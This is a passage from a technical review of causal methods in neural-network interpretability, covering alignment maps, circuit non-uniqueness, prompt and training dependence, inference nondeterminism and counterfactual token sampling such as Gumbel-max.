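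The first task was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs, with random vectors as the objects. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the two-step algorithm fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With the nonlinear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer seemed to show where the network holds the two comparisons. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still achieved over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

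The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task.

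The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the successes in untrained models. These results are compatible with the theorem because the experiments measure accuracy only on runs with a swap. A network can fail on ordinary sentences and still give the predicted answers whenever a trained map rewrites its activations. Checking accuracy on ordinary runs would expose these cases, but it would not expose a map that fits the wrong algorithm to a network that does the task.

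The maps failed for a third hierarchical equality algorithm, which only stores the first object for later use. Accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues reduced the training set to 1,000 swaps, a nonlinear map fitted over 99% of them, which suggests that it could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the maps as strikingly difficult to find, but that is true only for this third algorithm.

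The results show that high interchange intervention accuracy is not enough to conclude that the network runs the algorithm, because without a limit on the alignment map, the accuracy may come from the map. The inference may still be sound for some restricted class of maps, and there are three main proposals for what to require.

### Linear maps only

One proposal is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the false variable V. With a linear map, the effects of changing the two inputs in the source add up. Let the base be (1, 0), where G1 + G2 is 1.28. The algorithm predicts "true" for the source (0, 0), which differs from the base only in the first input, and for the source (1, 1), which differs only in the second. Each of these swaps must therefore raise the sum by more than 0.52. The source (0, 1) differs in both inputs, so it must raise the sum by more than 1.04, and the network outputs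 "true". But the algorithm predicts "false", because V is "no" for that source.

Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test with a known right answer. They took a task with two natural algorithms, both of which combine three equality judgements using "and" and "or", and trained one network to hold the intermediate variables of the first algorithm and another to hold those of the second. Linear maps fitted the right algorithm perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one reached only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. Nonlinear maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks. This is good evidence that flexible maps can hide a real difference, but weaker evidence that linear maps work in general, because the training had put the variables into particular neurons, where a linear map was bound to find them.

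Network architecture is another reason to expect linear encoding. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily read information that a weighted sum recovers. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that used linear methods to locate variables in tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and syntax.

The evidence for nonlinear representations comes mostly from small networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences. In these networks, the direction of a symbol's activation vector encoded which symbol it was, and the vector's magnitude encoded the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, and no linear map can separate them. Li and colleagues (2023) reported a nonlinear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello,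 although later work recovered the board linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

A linear alignment map can still work when a model represents a variable on a curve. Some language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, which Sutter and colleagues also count as evidence against linearity. No single direction can represent the day on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate, so a researcher can swap the day by swapping two coordinates.

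A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, so a failed search could mean either that the variable is absent or that the assumption is false. Nonlinear maps could find variables stored in other ways, but they may also make the test vacuous, and there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. Researchers who trained probes had faced a similar trade-off and tried several penalties for complexity without agreeing on one. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

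### Natural parts and independent content

Philosophers have proposed restrictions that do not depend on linearity. One requires the physical states behind each variable to form a natural kind. "Temperature between 20 and 21 degrees" might qualify, but "the state in minute 1, 4 or 7" would not. This restriction excludes the rock and probably the code numbers, but it needs a theory of naturalness, which interventionism does not supply.

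We could also require that the network's internal states represent the right things, for reasons independent of the alignment map. For example, a state would have to represent "these two inputs are equal" before we could count it as a value of V. Whether a state qualifies then depends on what makes it represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

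If the state's causal role is enough to meet these criteria, the false variable V meets them. Its coordinate carries information about whether the inputs are equal, because it identifies the input completely. Changing it changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. It can also misrepresent. If we set it to 10, meaning "equal", on the input (1, 0), the network wrongly answers "true". This causal role cannot justify the map, because the map created it. The restriction would have to rest on a theory in which a state's content comes from something other than its causal role, such as its history or its relation to the world outside the network.

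Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a strict interventionist has no reason to require either restriction. On that view, an explanation should show how to control the system and what would happen if things were different, and even the strangest map does this perfectly for its algorithm. Such a map also lets us set one variable while leaving the others alone.

### A circuit that takes another route

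The one-step circuit for comparing two pairs, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call M*, is a good test of intuitions about implementation. Its variables, here called E1 and E2 to avoid a clash with the direction D, are:

- E1: is the first pair equal?
- E2: do both pairs stand in the same relation?
- C: a copy of E2

E2 depends directly on all four inputs, and no part of the circuit takes E1 as an input. The translation from M* to the two-step algorithm sets B1 to E1 and sets B2 to "yes" exactly when E1 and E2 have the same value.

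Suppose the first pair is unequal and the second is equal. E1, E2 and C are then all "no". Changing E1 alone has no effect on C. But setting B1 to "yes" while keeping B2 fixed means changing both E1 and E2, so C becomes "yes", as the two-step algorithm predicts. Across all inputs, setting B1 to "yes" amounts to giving E2 a new rule, under which E2 is "yes" exactly when the second pair is equal.

Many people will feel that M* does not really run the two-step algorithm. Setting B1 requires changing two stored values, but that cannot be the reason, since raising S with D fixed also requires changing both neurons. A ban on nonlinear maps would exclude M*, because no weighted sum of E1 and E2 shows whether they agree. But the ban only restates the intuition unless there is an independent reason for it.

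Geiger, Harding and Icard count M* as an implementation and think the intuition is really about explanation. An example supports them. Suppose a fault makes a system treat the two values in the second pair as equal when they are (1, 0). A system that compares the pairs separately will then give a wrong answer for each of the four possible first pairs. In M*, E2 is in effect a table of 16 answers, and a fault can change just one of them, so someone who explained M* by the two-step algorithm would expect the wrong pattern of mistakes.

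### Requiring the explanation to generalise

They accept the theorem but ask for more than implementation. They argue that if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs, it is hard to see what we could demand beyond an abstraction. But we nearly always want to know how a system will behave on inputs we have not tried, or after further training, and the task is often open-ended.

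Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces stand in the same relation. If the child does this in two steps, we should expect the child to succeed with a pair of arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down", because the new comparison replaces the old one and the second step stays the same. An explanation in terms of M* gives no reason to expect this. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), where variables located with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in Turkish lira.

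An experiment by Sutter and colleagues fits this reply well. In the main version of the sentence-completion task, the training and test sentences differed but shared many names. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find the algorithm in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. In the trained model, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps worked reasonably well. The earlier success in the untrained model probably depended on learning facts about particular names, just as the code numbers depend on a list of inputs.

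New test cases are not always enough, however. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the objects were random vectors, so the test swaps used objects that were absent from the map's training data. Nonlinear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm. The test has to change something the map might depend on, such as the names, and a researcher may not know what that is. Testing on new inputs can also lead a researcher to reject a true explanation, because a network may run an algorithm only on the kinds of input it was trained on. In that case, failure on new inputs shows the limits of where the network uses the algorithm and doesn't refute the original finding.

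### Several explanations under a strict map

Restricting the map leaves fewer algorithms that fit, but often still more than one. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used the strictest kind of map, where the variables are groups of neurons and rotations are not allowed. The researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for an exhaustive search.

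One search started with two candidate algorithms and tried every group of neurons as a place for their intermediate variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in more than one place. The other search looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The tests therefore failed to identify a unique circuit, interpretation of a circuit, algorithm or location.

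Some of this variety is only a matter of labels. With inputs of 0 and 1, the two-neuron network's output Y also computes XOR. If an activation of 1 means "true", H1 stands for "x1 and not x2", and Y is true if either neuron's variable is. If 0 means "true", H1 stands for "x2 or not x1", and Y is true unless both variables are. The gates differ, but nobody would need an experiment to choose between them. The paper's broad definition of incompatible explanations covers any two that give different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different places. If one variable is found in two places, the network might simply store it twice.

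Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a less worrying form of non-uniqueness in larger models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on continuing repeated sequences, such as following "A B C D … A B C" with D. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

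The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but in this case they seem to correspond to one computation, at least at the level of whole components. Connections found in only one frequency band also helped in the others, and swapping activations between bands worked too. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches in the same band returned different circuits, so a difference between circuits need not mean separate mechanisms. When the researchers tested their method on small transformers that did use different components for two rules, it detected the difference.

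One can also ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. They check whether, after the best linear transformation, a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if this comparison cannot distinguish the two networks and 0 if it always can.

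They tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores were high between transformers with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The high scores may be partly because each group of 100 descended from a single hand-coded network, but common descent can't explain why the sorting algorithms resembled each other more than they resembled the counting ones. The method still assumes linearity, so it would miss a resemblance that only a nonlinear transformation reveals.

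When researchers can write down the rival explanations, they can choose interventions for which those explanations predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues automate this process in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Their program keeps a set of candidate models, runs such an intervention, discards the candidates that predicted wrongly, and stops when no permitted intervention separates the rest. They applied it to networks that read handwritten digits whose ink colour varied with the digit. Ordinary images could not distinguish the networks that relied on shape from those that relied on colour, but an average of 13.6 edits per image could.

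If the true model is among the candidates, every surviving candidate is guaranteed to agree with it on all the permitted interventions. Otherwise, the guarantee can fail without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues built cases in which a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, and 20 random interventions refuted 69% of the guarantees that covered that unit. When the surviving models agree, their shared predictions are therefore worth testing with interventions chosen independently of those models.

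## Inputs, weights and serving conditions: what is left outside the model

Alignment maps concern the variables inside a network, while the exogenous variables lie outside it. In most sciences, exogenous variables stand for whatever the researcher does not measure. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the usual description, in which each variable depends on its causes within the system and on its own exogenous "noise" term. Researchers usually treat these terms as independent of each other and, as *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out, typically assume a probability distribution for them.

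*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines exogenous variables in general as unobserved causes or environmental randomness, but in its account of networks they are the inputs. A network's neurons have no noise terms, and the researcher can read, choose and reuse the input. This makes individual counterfactuals easy, because nobody has to infer the input, but it makes averages harder to interpret, because the researcher chooses the distribution of inputs.

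### Averages that depend on the prompts

Suppose the two inputs to the two-neuron network always differ by 2. Setting H1 to 0 lowers Y by 2 if x1 is larger and has no effect if x2 is larger. If x1 is larger in 90% of the test inputs, the average drop is 1.8, and if x1 is larger in 10% of them, it is 0.2. For H2, the average drops are 0.2 and 1.8 respectively. Two researchers, each using one of these datasets, would disagree about which neuron matters more even though both measured correctly.

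Averages in medicine depend on the population too. In the drug example, a quarter of the patients were resistant, and giving the drug to everybody instead of nobody lowered survival from 40% to 25%. If three quarters had been resistant, it would have raised survival from 60% to 75%. But a health official has to treat a particular country's patients, and can find out how many of them are resistant.

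Prompts have no such population. The best candidate is probably the stream of requests a deployed model receives, but this stream changes with the product and its users. It may also contain hardly any examples of the rare behaviours safety researchers want to study. Many experiments instead use prompts generated from a few templates.

Asiaee proposes that researchers declare the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions, define the score as an average over both, and report a margin of error. The score has to lie between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, a standard bound puts the error at no more than

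√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 0.03. The bound fails if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good, which is how people often work. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. The simplest kind has a margin of 0.07 after 2,000 tests.

A better method accounts for how much the scores vary. Asiaee compared it with the simple method on GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuits had 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and their average recovery scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. The better method had a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. For the largest circuit, it needed 102 tests to establish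 a recovery of at least 0.90, while the simple method needed 1,875. Researchers can also focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results so that the average still applies to the declared distribution.

All this addresses sampling error but not the choice of distribution. With the dataset in which x1 is usually larger, more tests would narrow the interval around 1.8 but not move it closer to 0.2. Asiaee's sensitivity tests vary the interventions and the scoring rule, but not the kind of prompt.

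Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish whether a circuit search gives a different result because the researcher drew new prompts of the same kind or because the researcher phrased the prompts differently. They reduced the variation between draws with a better way of scoring connections, but the effect of phrasing remained. In one task, subject-verb agreement, "The book on the table" should lead to a singular verb. The circuits found in GPT-2 small for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, and the two groups shared almost no connections. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, Wu and colleagues think it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task.

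*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports that circuits for sentences like the one about Mary and John cluster by prompt format. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the two people's roles, while a Pythia model's circuits depended more on the wording.

However, different circuits may perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common words were interchangeable, and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave the same result. They changed the words but not the templates, so this does not contradict Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' evidence is mostly about overlap between circuits, but they describe one case in which a patch using a circuit from another prompt encouraged singular verbs when it should have encouraged plural ones. One case is weak evidence, but more tests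 of this kind would show whether the templates use different mechanisms.

An average effect is easier to apply to other inputs if we know what the effect depends on. In the two-neuron network, the average drop in Y is 2p, where p is the share of inputs with a larger x1, so anyone can calculate the average drop for their own inputs. The theory of transportability, which Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use, gives general conditions for applying an effect measured in one population to another. For a language model, nobody has a full list of the prompt features that an effect depends on, but researchers can at least report the effect separately for each kind of prompt they tried.

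### Inputs that vary together

The parts of a prompt are correlated because a person wrote them together. Someone who writes "the books" will usually continue with "are", not "is". But the causal model of the forward pass has no arrows from one input to another, so we can change any word without changing the others.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues relied on this in *Neural Network Attributions*, which they believed to be the first causal approach to attribution in neural networks. Attribution means working out how much each input contributes to the output. They define the effect of setting an input xi to the value α as

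E[Y | do(xi = α)] − baseline,

where E stands for the average. The baseline is the average of the first term over all values in the input's range. The direct way to find the first term is to set xi to α in every training example, leave the other inputs as they are and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a faster approximation based on the means and covariances of the inputs.

This method assumes that no input causes another, so setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Someone can paint over one part of a picture, for example, without changing the neighbouring pixels. The inputs may still be correlated, because they may share hidden common causes. In this version, those hidden causes are the exogenous variables and the inputs are endogenous. Later work describes the method as assuming independent inputs, which is a stronger assumption.

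The advantage is that correlated inputs do not get credit for each other's effects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small network to classify long sequences in which only the first three elements mattered. Their method correctly gave the third element no credit, because the network had not learned to use it. Replacing that element with random values in a million test sequences changed no predictions, while replacing the first changed 1,956 and replacing the second changed 9. A gradient-based method missed this, and they attributed its failure to the strong correlations between the elements.

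The disadvantage is that the method averages over combinations of inputs that may never occur. Suppose the two-neuron network receives only (3, 1) and (1, 3), equally often. Setting x1 to 3 in both gives (3, 1) and (3, 3), for which Y is 2 and 0, an average of 1. Setting x1 to 1 gives (1, 1) and (1, 3), and again an average of 1. Every value in between gives the same average, so the baseline is also 1 and the effect of x1 is 0 throughout its range. The same is true of x2, so the method attributes nothing to either input, although Y is the difference between them. Changing x1 changes Y on each input, but the increase on one cancels the decrease on the other.

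Sometimes one input causes another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. In the world, status affects education, and both affect the job. An ordinary network treats the three as parallel inputs, so changing status leaves the other two unchanged and captures only its direct effect. Reddy and colleagues consider the distinction between direct and indirect effects important for fairness, because they think status may affect the prediction through education and job but should not affect it directly.

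The two effects can cancel. Suppose the process that generates the two-neuron network's inputs always sets x2 to x1 − 2. We start from (3, 1) and raise x1 to 5. If x2 stays at 1, Y rises from 2 to 4. If x2 changes with x1, the input becomes (5, 3) and Y stays at 2. The direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is −2 and the total is 0.

To measure indirect effects, Reddy and colleagues add connections between the inputs, based on a known causal graph, and train them with the rest of the network. The graph can be partial, but they must assume there are no hidden common causes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allowed hidden common causes but ruled out links between inputs. Reddy and colleagues' newer method also requires a specially trained network, so it cannot explain an existing one.

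Nobody has such a graph for prompts. A researcher who changes "books" to "book" and leaves "are" in place learns how the network responds to that exact string. How the network would have responded if the writer had meant a single book also depends on what the writer would have written, which the forward pass does not model.

### Weights as constants and as variables

The usual model treats the weights as constants. This is enough for any question about what a particular network would do with other inputs or activations, but not for questions about other weights.

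We can turn a weight into a variable. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses "mechanised" causal models, which contain mechanism variables as well as ordinary ones. The values of the mechanism variables determine how the ordinary variables depend on their causes. In the two-neuron network, we could write H1 = ReLU(w·x1 − x2), where w is normally 1. Setting w to 2 is a soft intervention on H1. It raises H1 from 2 to 5 on the input (3, 1) and leaves it at 0 on (1, 3). We can now use the model to predict the effect of changing or deleting a connection, but it still doesn't explain why w was 1.

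A structural causal model can explain why a network came to behave as it does only if it includes causes of the weights. These could include the training data, the random starting weights and the training procedure. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses a causal model in which the training data influence the weights and the weights influence the outputs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) places the mechanism variables under a separate causal model.

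No experiment on the forward pass can show why a network has the weights it has. Our two-neuron network computes the absolute difference between its inputs because somebody chose its weights by hand. A second network could have learned the same weights from training examples, and every intervention on the neurons would have the same result in both networks.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that AI researchers mostly ask why a model did something on a given input, when it would be more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour. They also point out that most circuit studies examine a single model. If someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we usually don't know whether the same model trained from another random start would have it. Researchers who average over several random starts treat the differences between them as noise, often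 without deciding to.

How a trained network computes its output is a separate question from how it came to have its weights, and which matters more depends on the purpose. Once the weights are fixed, the training data have no further effect on the output, so someone predicting the effect of an edit to a finished model can ignore its history. Someone trying to make the next model better also needs to consider how this one was trained.

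Questions about training have the same kind of ambiguity as questions about activations. Data attribution tries to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that an example's influence depends on three choices:

- the behaviour that the researcher measures
- the change to the example, such as removing it or giving it more weight
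- the training process that turns this change into a new model

They tested this with a classifier of clothing images simple enough to have exactly one best set of weights, so they could compute influences accurately. Different choices still produced different rankings of the training examples. Ranking them by their effect on the error for a test image gave a substantially different order from ranking them by their effect on the classifier's raw score. Removing an example also gave a different order from giving it more weight. The influence after a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the influence after re-optimising the model for a tiny change in an example's weight. Better approximation would not have removed these disagreements, although researchers often blame approximation for disagreements of this kind.

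Training also has exogenous variables. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note that the same dataset can produce different models because the starting weights and the grouping of the data are random. They study how a training example affects the distribution of outputs over many training runs, and they find examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

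*MAGIC* (2025) asks instead what one specific model would have been like with different data. The usual methods can't show this because they predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. The researcher has to hold the randomness of training fixed so that only the data vary. In Pearl's terms, averaging over random starts gives the effect of an intervention, which is his second level, while keeping the actual start gives a counterfactual about one model, which is his third. Biderman and colleagues add that examples from late in training have more influence, so methods that reshuffle the data measure something different from methods that keep the original order. They think researchers often confuse the two.

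Even "the same training with one example removed" can be unclear. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. Removing one example changes the learner's behaviour and therefore the later data. A researcher who removes the example from the record but keeps the later data misses part of the effect.

### Results that depend on other people's requests

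On a shared server, a model's output is usually not a deterministic function of the prompt, even when the weights are fixed and the temperature is 0. Temperature controls how random the drawing of tokens is, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable token. This should remove the only randomness that seems to remain once the input and weights are fixed.

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes an experiment with a large Qwen3 model. The researchers sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen answers had a less than 8% chance of matching. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11,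 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal probabilities, and every later token is then computed from a different text.

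According to Thinking Machines, the same request can give different results because the server's load varies, which a user can neither see nor control. A common explanation had been that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines reject this for the forward pass, because it gives identical results when the server receives exactly the same set of requests. The content of other people's requests does not affect the answer either.

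The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting the low-level programs so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the system. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

A network at temperature 0 is therefore a deterministic function of its prompt if its equations are computed with exact arithmetic, or if the program runs on the same hardware and software with the same batch. The service that most people use doesn't meet these conditions, so its output can vary for the same prompt unless the provider has removed the dependence on batch size. A causal model of that service needs the state of the batch as another exogenous variable. For the user, this is an ordinary exogenous variable, unobserved and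 best treated as noise.

This qualifies the earlier point that running a network again gives exact counterfactuals. If a user changes one word of a prompt and gets a different answer from a shared server, the word may not be the reason, since the unchanged prompt could have given a different answer too. Researchers who run a model themselves can avoid the problem by using the same batch size for the original and patched runs. Otherwise the measured effect of a patch includes some rounding error, which matters most when the effect is small or two tokens are nearly tied.

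Rounding can also affect the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Often one program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In one of Thinking Machines' training runs, the model's reward collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the researchers either applied a standard correction or made the two programs agree exactly.

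## Random sampling and what the model would have said

Someone who runs a language model on their own machine with a fixed batch size gets repeatable probabilities for the next token. At any temperature above 0, a sampler draws a token at random from those probabilities. Running the network on a different prompt shows what the probabilities would have been, but not which token the sampler would have drawn.

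Suppose the next token is either A or B. On the user's prompt, A had a probability of 0.6, and the sampler drew A. On another prompt, A has a probability of 0.5. If the user had sent that prompt instead, how likely is it that the sampler would still have drawn A?

If a model says A with probability 0.6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, those probabilities don't determine how often the same random draw would give A on both. That share is at most 0.5, because A comes up only half the time on the second prompt. It is at least 0.1, because 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than 1. Dividing the share by 0.6 gives the probability that the model would have said A on the second prompt, given that it said A on the first.

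| How the draws are related | A on both prompts | Probability that the answer would still have been A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As opposed as possible | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Unrelated | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| As similar as possible | 0.5 | 0.833 |

Any value between the extremes is also possible, and the range can be wider. If A had a probability of 0.3 on the actual prompt and 0.4 on the other, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a two-valued example where the range also runs from 0 to 1.

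Running the model more often gives better estimates of the probabilities but doesn't narrow the range of possible counterfactual answers. As with the struck match and the two coins, the cases differ only in how unobserved quantities are related to each other. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study which assumptions would make every counterfactual answer definite. Knowing the results of observations and interventions is usually not enough, but recovering the exact noise isn't necessary. For example, a sampler that used 1 − U in place of the random number U would give the same counterfactuals if its equation were adjusted to match.

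### Samplers with the same probabilities

To include the random draw in a structural causal model, we write each token as a function of the probabilities and an exogenous noise variable. Many functions produce the right probabilities, but they can imply completely different counterfactuals.

One classic method samples by cumulative probability. The sampler puts the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number U. On a computer, U usually comes from a pseudorandom number generator. This is a deterministic program that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random.

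Suppose tokens 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the actual prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the other, and the sampler drew token 2. If the vocabulary is ordered 1, 2, 3, U must have been between 0.5 and 0.8. On the other prompt, token 3 covers the whole range above 0.5, so the sampler would certainly have drawn token 3. If the order is 1, 3, 2, U must have been above 0.7. Token 2 also covers that range on the other prompt, so the sampler would certainly have drawn token 2 again.

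The network and its probabilities are the same in both cases. Only the numbering of the vocabulary differs, and nobody chose that numbering with counterfactuals in mind.

### Gumbel-max and counterfactual stability

Two groups working at the same time proposed a sampler that doesn't depend on the order: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max construction, in which every token t gets its own noise term G_t and the highest total wins:

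token = the t with the largest value of log p_t + G_t.

The noise terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which one can produce from a uniform random number U as −log(−log U). Each token is then chosen with probability exactly p_t. To find a counterfactual, one keeps the noise and changes the probabilities. The three-token example works out as follows for one possible set of noise values.

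| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total on the actual prompt | −0.59 | **−0.20** | −1.01 |
| Total on the other prompt | −1.51 | −0.20 | **−0.09** |

With this noise, the sampler draws token 2 on the actual prompt and would have drawn token 3 on the other. Other noise values would also have led to token 2, so we have to average over all of them. The result is quite different from those of the other samplers:

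| Sampler | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated draws | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cumulative, order 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cumulative, order 1, 3, 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 77% | 23% |

Gumbel-max never switches to token 1 here because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Under this property, if the sampler drew token i, the counterfactual can be a different token j only if changing the prompt multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, the factors are 0.4 for token 1, 1 for token 2 and 2.5 for token 3, so only token 3 can replace token 2.

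Token i was sampled on the actual prompt, so log p_i + G_i was greater than log p_j + G_j. For j to be sampled on the other prompt, where the probabilities are p′, log p′_j + G_j must be greater than log p′_i + G_i. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and shows that j can replace i only if p′_j/p_j > p′_i/p_i.

With two tokens, stability alone determines the answer, which is 0.833 in the example with A and B. With three or more, stable methods can give different answers. For the pair of prompts above, cumulative sampling in the order 1, 3, 2 is also stable, but it always keeps token 2, while Gumbel-max keeps it 77% of the time.

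Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for Gumbel noise using a 1927 model of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise and the highest total wins. If the scores are a language model's log probabilities, and the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, then with more than two options the noise must be Gumbel. But this argument assumes that a sampler works like Thurstone's model of human judgement, and nothing requires it to. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is mostly an appeal to precedent.

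Chatzi and colleagues build the sampler into the model's software and record the state of the random number generator at every token so they can reuse the same noise later. In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the noise. The next sentence was identical, but then the stories diverged, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

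They also changed one token in each answer to 2,000 questions and regenerated the rest, doing this twice per answer. The new text was closer to the original when they replayed the noise than when they used fresh noise. Replaying the noise also brought the text closer with cumulative sampling, but by less.

The story shows that the model's probabilities depend on the captain's name, since replaying the same noise with unchanged probabilities would have reproduced the original. It is much weaker evidence that Maeve "would have" had a happy ending. The noise is tied to positions in the text, so once one version is a word longer, the noise that helped select "island" in one story may help select "the" in the other.

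### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text, which is Pearl's abduction step applied to a language model. At each position, their procedure draws a total for the token that appears in the text, then a lower total for every other token. Subtracting each token's log probability from its total leaves noise that would have produced the observed token. Repeating the procedure gives different noise and sometimes a different counterfactual.

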